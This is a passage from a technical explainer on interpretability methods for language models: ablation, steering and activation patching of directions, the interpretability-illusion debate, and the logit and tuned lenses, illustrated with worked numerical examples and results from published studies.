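Ablation tests necessity. If removing the direction from the Paris prompt lowers the log-probability of " French", that is evidence that the prediction depended on it. Steering and patching test sufficiency, in this case whether raising the projection on the Rome prompt is enough to make the model answer " French". A direction can pass either test and fail the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a model may store the same feature in a second place,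 or have backup components that become active when the feature changes. Ablation can then have no effect even though the model normally uses the direction. Conversely, steering can succeed along a direction that hardly varies in ordinary use.

Patching tests whether the difference between two particular prompts runs through $v$. Researchers often report the result as a share of that difference. If $m$ is the output measure and the patch goes from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$, the normalised effect is

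$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B},$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it did as much as replacing the whole prompt. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of a direction separating true from false statements, Marks and Tegmark used a score of this kind on the difference between the model's probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE". Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites that study, along with work by Tigges and colleagues (2023) on a sentiment direction, as evidence that models represent many such properties linearly.

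### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used ablation to find out which grammatical properties a model relies on when it predicts words. They studied BERT, an older model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech from the last layer's activations, then projected out the directions the classifier had used. They repeated this on what remained, training a new classifier each time, until the classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

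Some properties were easy to read but did not matter for BERT's accuracy. A classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, classifier accuracy had practically no correlation with how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy.

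BERT's predictions did depend on part of speech. Removing a coarse, 12-category version of it lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. In a harder version of the task, with the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the removal, BERT tended to put nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

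Removing information about the grammatical relations between words reduced BERT's accuracy to 7%, but this meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in its activations. Removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12%, so the loss of grammatical information explains little of the drop.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and added two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's mean activation and the mean of all the others. LEACE provably removes all the information about the property that a linear classifier could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the result for random directions in brackets.

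| What was removed, and how | Grammatical relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Repeated projection, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| Repeated projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

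In the repeat of the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties. The gentler methods needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations to bring classifiers close to chance. BERT also lost far less accuracy with these methods, which suggests that most of the original damage came from losing unrelated information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the activations and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to about 97% with both gentler methods, but to only 87% for grammatical relations with the original method.

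There is therefore still evidence that BERT uses these properties, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Removing grammatical relations caused a 15-point drop with mean projection and a 7-point drop with LEACE. All these methods remove only information that a linear classifier can detect. Elazar and colleagues also warn that a classifier may rely on something that only correlates with the property, in which case the ablation removes that too.

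### Choosing the layer, position and strength

The best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it, as in the earlier study of emotion. Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and found that removing part-of-speech information harmed the model's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, though classifiers could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Researchers therefore usually try every layer and keep the one with the largest effect.

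Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering directions on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's behaviour or personality. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The steering direction is the average difference between the two answers' activations, taken at the answer's letter or at "Yes" or "No". They used 40% of each dataset to compute the direction, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test. The best layer was about the same for most datasets, and they used layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

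The direction was added only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The position changes what the experiment tests. In the Paris prompt, a change at "is" tests how the final position uses the direction, while a change at "Paris" tests whether attention carries it to later positions. Changing every position at once usually gives the largest effect but doesn't show which positions cause it.

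The strength $\alpha$ means little unless the length of the vector is known. If the vector is an unscaled difference of means, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average for prompts without the property to the average for prompts with it. For the French direction, this shift has length 4, so the same intervention requires $\alpha = 4$ when the vector is scaled to length 1. Tan and colleagues used unscaled differences and seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Negative strengths are a useful check because they should make the behaviour less likely.

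They then plotted the logit difference between the two answers against strength, fitted a straight line, and called its slope the steerability. Because their strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope simplifies to

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i m_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_i \alpha_i m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the logit difference at strength $\alpha_i$. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 7.4.

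### How the output changes with steering strength

For small changes, a plot of logit difference against $\alpha$ is close to a straight line, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. Tan and colleagues point out that a straight line over a small range is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which requires the relation to be linear over a much wider range.

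Probabilities can rise and then fall even when every logit changes in a straight line. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work this out for a simplified model that turns a vector for each context directly into logits with a single matrix. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that each token belongs to one concept, and that the steering vector is a difference of means. Steering then adds $\alpha k_w$ to the logit of token $w$, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Here $k_w$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept minus its average in contexts that don't. If $p_w$ is the token's probability before steering, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

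$$p_w(\alpha) = \frac{p_w\, e^{\alpha k_w}}{\sum_v p_v\, e^{\alpha k_v}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_w(\alpha) = k_w - \sum_v p_v(\alpha)\, k_v.$$

A token gains probability as long as its push $k_w$ is larger than the probability-weighted average push. This average grows with $\alpha$, because probability moves to the tokens with the largest pushes, and eventually exceeds every push except the largest. In the following example, the pushes are 0 for " English", 2 for " French" and 3 for " français".

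| $\alpha$ | " English" | " French" | " français" | Logit of " French" minus " English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 7.0 |

The logit difference rises by 2 for every unit of strength, but the probability of " French" peaks slightly above $\alpha = 1$ and then falls. A researcher who measured only this probability, and only at $\alpha = 4$, would conclude that the French direction suppresses " French".

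Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens have a single peak like this, and that tokens belonging to the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others. This leaves a range of strengths where the target tokens have become more likely but the distribution hasn't yet concentrated on a few of them. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so no single strength is best for all prompts. They report that experiments on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones, support the theory.

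In a real transformer, the logit difference stops rising too. Most current models normalise the residual stream before every attention block and MLP, which limits how much each block can add to it. The term $\alpha v$ has no such limit, so at a very large $\alpha$ it dwarfs everything else at the steered position. If that is the last position, the final normalisation removes the length and leaves little but the direction itself. Under RMSNorm, the logits approach

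$$z \to \frac{1}{s(v)}\, W_U(\gamma \odot v),$$

whatever the prompt was. These are the scores in the direction's token list, multiplied by a constant. The curve flattens out at the logit difference in that list, which may even have the opposite sign from the effect at small $\alpha$. An experiment meant to measure the total effect would then be measuring little more than the direct effect.

Steering usually stops being informative well before that limit. Suppose the projections onto the French direction vary with a standard deviation of 1 around their averages of 2 and 6. Steering the Rome prompt by 4 puts it in the middle of the French range. Steering it by 20 gives a projection of 22, which is 16 standard deviations above the French average. The later layers never received such an input during training, so their response is poor evidence of how they process ordinary prompts about France.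 Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong steering sometimes harmed a model about as much as halving its pretraining compute would have. Plotting the model's log-probability on ordinary text against $\alpha$ also helps, because it shows where the general damage begins.

### Steering that works on average but fails on many inputs

An average slope can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If the slope is 2 for half the questions and −1 for the other half, the average is 0.5, the same as if steering had a weak effect on every question. Tan and colleagues calculated a slope for every question and found that slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

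Part of the variation came from the answer format. The slopes sometimes differed considerably depending on whether the desired answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". For example, a direction that pushes towards the behaviour with a slope of 1 and towards the letter "A" with a slope of 2 would have a measured slope of 3 when the desired answer is "A" and −1 when it is "B". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters when they computed the directions, so balancing isn't enough to prevent the problem. The preferred letter differed between datasets, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

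Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. It also carried over fairly well to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between results with and without these instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering carried over somewhat less well when the instructions changed the model's normal behaviour a lot. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model when it would otherwise behave differently.

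Braun used 36 datasets and the same Llama model to look for properties of the training examples that predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. The steering direction is the average of the difference vectors from each pair of examples. As in the earlier work on separation, steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along this direction. It was also more reliable when the difference vectors pointed in similar directions, which makes sense because an average of vectors that point in very different directions may not describe any of them well. Both properties can be checked before steering, but the evidence that they predict reliability is correlational.

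Braun also computed directions for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The directions differed noticeably but steered about equally well. So a direction that steers well may be one of many that do, and its success doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models several generations old. Results on newer models are just as uneven. Srivastav could switch Qwen 3.5 into Chinese almost completely, but Walsh and Barkett could not reliably shift Gemma 3's bets, even though the direction they used separated their prompts well. So the property being steered probably matters more than the model's age.

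### Controls

The usual control for steering, as in Srivastav's tests, is a random direction of the same length. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.03. Some random directions will still affect the chosen tokens by chance, so testing one isn't enough. With 100 of them, a researcher can report how many had an effect as large as the real direction's.

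Random directions can, however, be too weak a baseline. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a direction chosen uniformly at random mostly covers those with little variation. Suppose 10 of 768 dimensions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The variance along a random direction then averages about 2.3. If the researcher instead draws the direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, the average is over 50, so ablating it removes more than twenty times as much variation on average.

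In the BERT experiment, the 41 directions that mean projection removed probably carried much more variation than the 41 random ones, so some of the 15-point drop may be due to the amount of variation removed rather than its grammatical content. The recovery after adding the labels back suggests that losing grammatical information still caused a large part of the drop. For steering, a stricter control is a real direction for a related property. For example, a German direction of the same length would show whether the French direction promotes " French" in particular or the names of languages in general.

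Unrelated prompts also test whether a direction's effect is specific. After "Two plus two equals", a French direction should barely change the probability of " four", and " French" should remain unlikely. If steering makes " French" the top token here too, it has probably made the word more likely in general without changing the model's representation of the answer. KL divergence on ordinary text will also reveal side effects on tokens the researcher didn't think to check.

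Choosing the layer with the largest measured effect biases the result upward. If a direction has no effect at any of 32 layers and the measurements have independent errors, the largest of the 32 results will still be about two standard errors above zero on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Choosing the layer and strength on some prompts and measuring the effect on others, as Tan and colleagues did, avoids the bias. If a comparison with random directions uses the prompts on which the layer was chosen, it should also use the best layer for each random direction.

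### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

A direction can pass all these controls even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network computes three hidden numbers from an input $x$, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The information travels through $h_3$. The number $h_1$ is disconnected because it has weight 0 in the output. They call $h_2$ dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

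Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one, and patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

```
run with input 1:            h = (1, 0, 1)    output 1
run with input 5:            h = (5, 0, 5)    output 5
difference along v:              (2, 2, 0)
patched activation:          h = (3, 2, 1)    output 0*3 + 2*2 + 1*1 = 5
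```

The patch changes the output exactly as the new input would, even though it doesn't change $h_3$. The inputs differ along $v$ because they differ in $h_1$, and the patch writes part of that difference into $h_2$, where it affects the output. Ablation is equally misleading. Removing $v$ from the run with input 1 gives $h = (0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and an output of 0, so $v$ also seems necessary. Testing more inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patch works for all of them.

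To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used the earlier task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small solves it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction such that patching along it changes the output as desired. They applied it to the 3,072 hidden numbers in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from the output.

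They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. At a 100% reduction the two names have equal logits, and above that the repeated name has the higher logit. They also patched with the disconnected part of the direction removed. The residual stream has no obviously disconnected part, so there they removed the part that the most important later heads cannot read.

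| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that direction's effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

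Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the model's answer about a landmark's location from one city to another. They also connect it to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights. They argue that activating a dormant path would explain why such edits can succeed at layers that don't seem to store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. In their view, these are facts about how a network distributes information, and the test for illusions is unsound. They applied the test to $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal in the tiny network. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the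 test would reject the genuine direction.

This figure depends on whether the direction is scaled to length 1 before patching, as is normally done. With scaling, the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues expected scaling to increase the discrepancy, but scaling removes it. Their conclusion about the tiny network still holds, because the misleading direction also passes with scaling. Without scaling, the misleading direction scores 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. The network has only one output number, so only one hidden direction affects the output, and the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one. A real MLP has hundreds of outputs, so this failure doesn't directly apply to it.

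Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction had little effect to begin with. Patching it made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They show that a 50% reduction in logit difference can be trivial, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing the difference by 46.7% lowers that ratio to about 6.5, which is a substantial change for a single direction, even if it rarely changes which name the model prefers.

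Their objection to the landmark experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each may only produce that one answer. A direction that worked on many unseen landmarks would be better evidence about how the model stores locations. The objection doesn't apply to the names experiment, which tested the direction on new sentences.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a part of a model. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the tiny network's hidden space can make the misleading direction look genuine and vice versa. They also can't rule out that the real MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because the same construction should work in almost any MLP that lies between two components exchanging information. The result with random weights seems to me the best evidence for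 their view, since randomizing the weights would destroy any cancelling signals the model had learned.

A successful patch shows what a direction can do to the output, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary run.

Both groups found their best direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The direction from Wu and colleagues' own search there changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% inside the MLP. Everything that earlier layers computed at a position passes through the stream at that point, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in it that leaves all later components unaffected. A direction could still have a weaker version of the problem if one part of it varies a lot but has little effect and another part has a strong effect but hardly varies. Makelov and colleagues checked for this by separately computing the direction to which the heads that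 copy the name are most sensitive. Its cosine with the direction from the search was 0.78, and projections onto each direction clearly separated the two orders of names.

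## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens read from intermediate layers?

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) named in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, converts the hidden state after each layer into next-token scores as though that layer were the last. Researchers can use it to follow how a prediction develops in a single ordinary run, without intervening. It gives unusable results in some models, so *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. The two lenses can rank tokens very differently for the same hidden state.

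### Treating an intermediate state as the last one

The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

As Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens readout at layer $\ell$ is the output the model would produce if every block after that layer added nothing. After the last layer, no blocks remain, so the readout is exactly the model's output.

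Researchers usually track each layer's top token, the rank of the eventual answer, and the KL divergence between the final distribution and the layer's. The table adds two invented earlier layers to the three-token example, whose final logits are 5, 3 and 1.

| Layer | Logits of " French", " English", " spoken" | Top token | Rank of " French" | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
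| Early | 0, 1, 2 | " spoken" | 3 | 1.82 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 1 | " English" | 2 | 0.87 |
| Last | 5, 3, 1 | " French" | 1 | 0 |

### What the logit lens found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, while it read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor", and "oregressive" replaced it further up. After "175", the lens gave "million" before the model settled on a comma (the text had "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually among the leading candidates already.

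The input token mostly disappeared from the top of the list after the first layer. The state after one layer already resembled the last layer's output more than the input, as measured by KL divergence from the final output. nostalgebraist later qualified this, because KL divergence is not a true distance and the change across the first layer looked much smaller when measured from the input. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

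One test sentence used the word "plasma" twice. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. The information needed to predict it must have been somewhere in the model before that, perhaps at the position of the first "plasma", and a late attention head could have copied it from there. A token's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

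The logit lens may not work on every model. nostalgebraist notes that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its activations at every layer, which would make the intermediate readouts meaningless. Residual connections make this less likely, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the state in the same coordinates. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights during training, may also help by favouring many small changes over one large one. For example, splitting a change of size 1 into ten steps of 0.1 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1.

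Belrose and colleagues found some evidence for this picture of gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. Deleting any single layer except the first barely increased the model's loss. They also compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that makes predictions worse. In every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly away from the gradient. The cosines between the updates and the gradient were small, never above 0.05 in size, but far larger than chance would produce in a space with over 8 million dimensions.

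### Models in which the logit lens fails

The year after the original post, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. He then tried running the state through the model's last layer before unembedding it, which was only partly successful. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 even with this modification. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first, instead of a plausible next word, in more than half the layers.

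One likely cause is that earlier layers use different coordinates from the unembedding. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding, and that an earlier layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the computation that follows. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding scores " French" by the first and " English" by the second. A middle layer could store the answer "French" as $(0, 3)$, and a later MLP could add $(3, -3)$ to turn it into $(3, 0)$. The logit lens would then give " English" at the middle layer whenever the model was about to answer " French".

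Belrose and colleagues found signs of such drift in Pythia 12B. The covariance of the activations changed steadily with depth, and often changed sharply at the final layer. A few dimensions also had extremely high variance in only some layers, which can distort a readout designed for the relative scales of the final layer's dimensions.

Another cause is the logit lens's assumption that later blocks add zero. If they add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the model may depend on that vector, and leaving it out shifts every readout in the same way. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's probabilities, each averaged over a large amount of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens's average probability for a token was typically 16 to 32 times too small, weighting each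 token by how often the model predicts it. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared.

A biased readout gives a misleading picture of how the model's prediction changes across layers. If the lens gives " the" too low a probability at layer 10 on nearly every prompt, a rise in that probability between layers 10 and 20 may have nothing to do with the prompt.

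### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens inserts a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the usual readout:

$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix can undo a change of coordinates, such as the swap in the French example, and the vector can replace the average contribution of the later layers. Belrose and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

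$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, q_\ell^{\text{tuned}}\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution at the same position. The training target is the model's own output, right or wrong, and not the word that actually came next in the text. This gives the lens no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know.

Each matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Keeping the model's own unembedding greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. For a model with 4,096 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $A_\ell$ has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 205 million.

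The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the true next token) at every layer of the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding the middle layers directly gave an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and a learned affine map raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36.

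Low bias alone doesn't show that a lens's output contains information about the prompt. A lens that ignored its input and always gave the same distribution $q$ would minimize the training objective when $q$ equalled the average of the model's outputs. It would then have zero bias but contain no information about any prompt. The perplexity results are better evidence, and so is the transfer of lenses between layers and models. A tuned lens for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. One trained on the LLaMA 13B base model also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence from the model's output.

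### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A trained lens could make good predictions from information that the model never uses, like any other probe. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure they call causal basis extraction. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ of the hidden state as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\Big],$$

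where $r(h, v)$ is mean ablation along $v$. With the tuned lens as $f$, they search for the unit vector with the greatest influence, then for the most influential vector perpendicular to it, and so on. This gives a list of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the lens depends on them. They then ablate each direction in the model itself, at all positions, run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence in the final output.

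At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' influence on the lens's output and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, so the lens did not appear to rely on information that the later layers ignore. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

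Two directions can matter equally and still push towards different tokens, so Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens and the model change in the same way. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the activation's part along them with its value from a random other text. For each token $v$, let $s_v$ be the change in log-probability under the lens and $r_v$ the change in the model's output, each minus its average over tokens weighted by the model's original probabilities $w_v$. The agreement is the weighted cosine

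$$\frac{\sum_v w_v\, s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}},$$

which is 1 when the lens and the model shift towards the same tokens in the same proportions. In Pythia 160M, agreement rose towards the later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

### A readout of the layer, or a guess about the answer?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training rewards predicting the model's output, regardless of what the layer contains. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the logit lens to test whether Llama-2 passes through English when it works in other languages. If a middle layer held the English word "flower" and the model went on to produce the Chinese word, a well-trained tuned lens would learn to convert the English word into the Chinese one, and the training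 would "optimize away" the evidence of English.

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts asking for Chinese translations of French, German and Russian words, and found that English appeared before Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word became the more probable of the two in about the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones, not that the model first translates into English and then from English into Chinese.

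A tuned lens can also rank the correct answer first before the model has computed it. Suppose the next word should be the colour of the planet named after the Roman god of war, and a middle layer has identified the planet as Mars but not yet retrieved its colour. The fitted map might add 4 to the score of every colour word because the next word should be a colour. The Mars information might add 3 to " Mars" and 2 to " red", because the two words often appear together. " red" then scores 6, other colours score 4 and " Mars" scores 3, so the lens ranks " red" first although no layer has retrieved the colour yet.

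The tuned lens seems to miss some intermediate concepts that the logit lens shows. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a prompt on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars and then answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, but above it showed Mars and then "red". Across several sets of such prompts, the tuned lens recovered the intermediate concept less often than the logit lens.

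Causal basis extraction doesn't answer this objection. In the Mars example, removing the Mars direction would lower the probability of " red" in both the lens's output and the model's, since the model needs the planet to find the colour. Both would depend on the same direction and change in the same way, even though the lens had reached " red" by a shortcut.

The tuned lens can decode an intermediate step instead of the final answer. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the model completes a passage about "the best of times" with "worst", and the tuned lens decoded the output of one unit in layer 5 as "opposite", a step towards that answer. But a whole hidden state contains far more information about the answer than a single unit's output, so a map trained to predict the model's output has more to work with.

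The earliest layers pose a different problem because they may contain little information for predicting the next token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models on Wikipedia text in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with about 33% for the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and then refine them.

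I think the lens's training explains much of this pattern. When a state contains little usable information, the lens can minimise its loss by predicting common tokens, whether or not the model is predicting anything. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 support this explanation. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every prompt. The Pythia readout can't have been purely constant, though, because a constant would put the same token first every time, and nearly a quarter of the top tokens were outside the ten most common. Gupta and colleagues also say that ablations of the lens confirmed that their results reflect information in the early layers.

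The evidence is stronger for the middle layers. When Pythia 6.9B answers multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens ranks the valid options as the most likely next tokens partway through the model, before one option clearly leads. To test this, researchers patched the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose options were "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. The switch came at about the layer where the lens first ranked the valid options highest. So the lens got the timing right, although the experiment doesn't test whether it ranks the options in the correct order at each layer.

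### Where a wrong letter count takes over

When a probe shows that a model has the right information but the model still answers wrongly, a layer-by-layer readout can help locate the error. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly.

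Linear probes could nevertheless read the correct count from the state at the end of the word. Their accuracy was above 80% at most layers on words not used to train them, and they could read the count even when the model later answered wrongly. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. Some information is therefore lost between the two positions, but not enough to explain why the model's answers are barely better than chance.

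Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the end of about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's eventual answer. This gap opened mainly at the end of the network, where the final layer raised the probability of the model's wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Because they read the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, they could also separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP within a layer.

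| Component | Suppression in Qwen2.5-3B | Suppression in LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-last layer | about 4 points | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

A probe couldn't have produced this table, because it shows whether the count is present but not which answer the state favours. The readout is also unusually trustworthy at this depth. No block follows the last MLP, so the readout just before it is exactly what the model would output if that MLP added nothing. (If the MLP normally adds a large constant, the comparison would still exaggerate its role on these prompts.)

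"Suppression" may be too strong a word for what Datta and colleagues measured. Suppose the lens gives the wrong answer and the right answer a probability of 0.01 each in a middle layer, and their final probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.30, even though the right answer has become twenty times as likely. The study also selected prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to be positive at the end. The gap shows where the wrong answer took the lead, but not that the right answer was ever ahead. It would be more informative to measure how often the readout just before the last MLP ranks the right count first.

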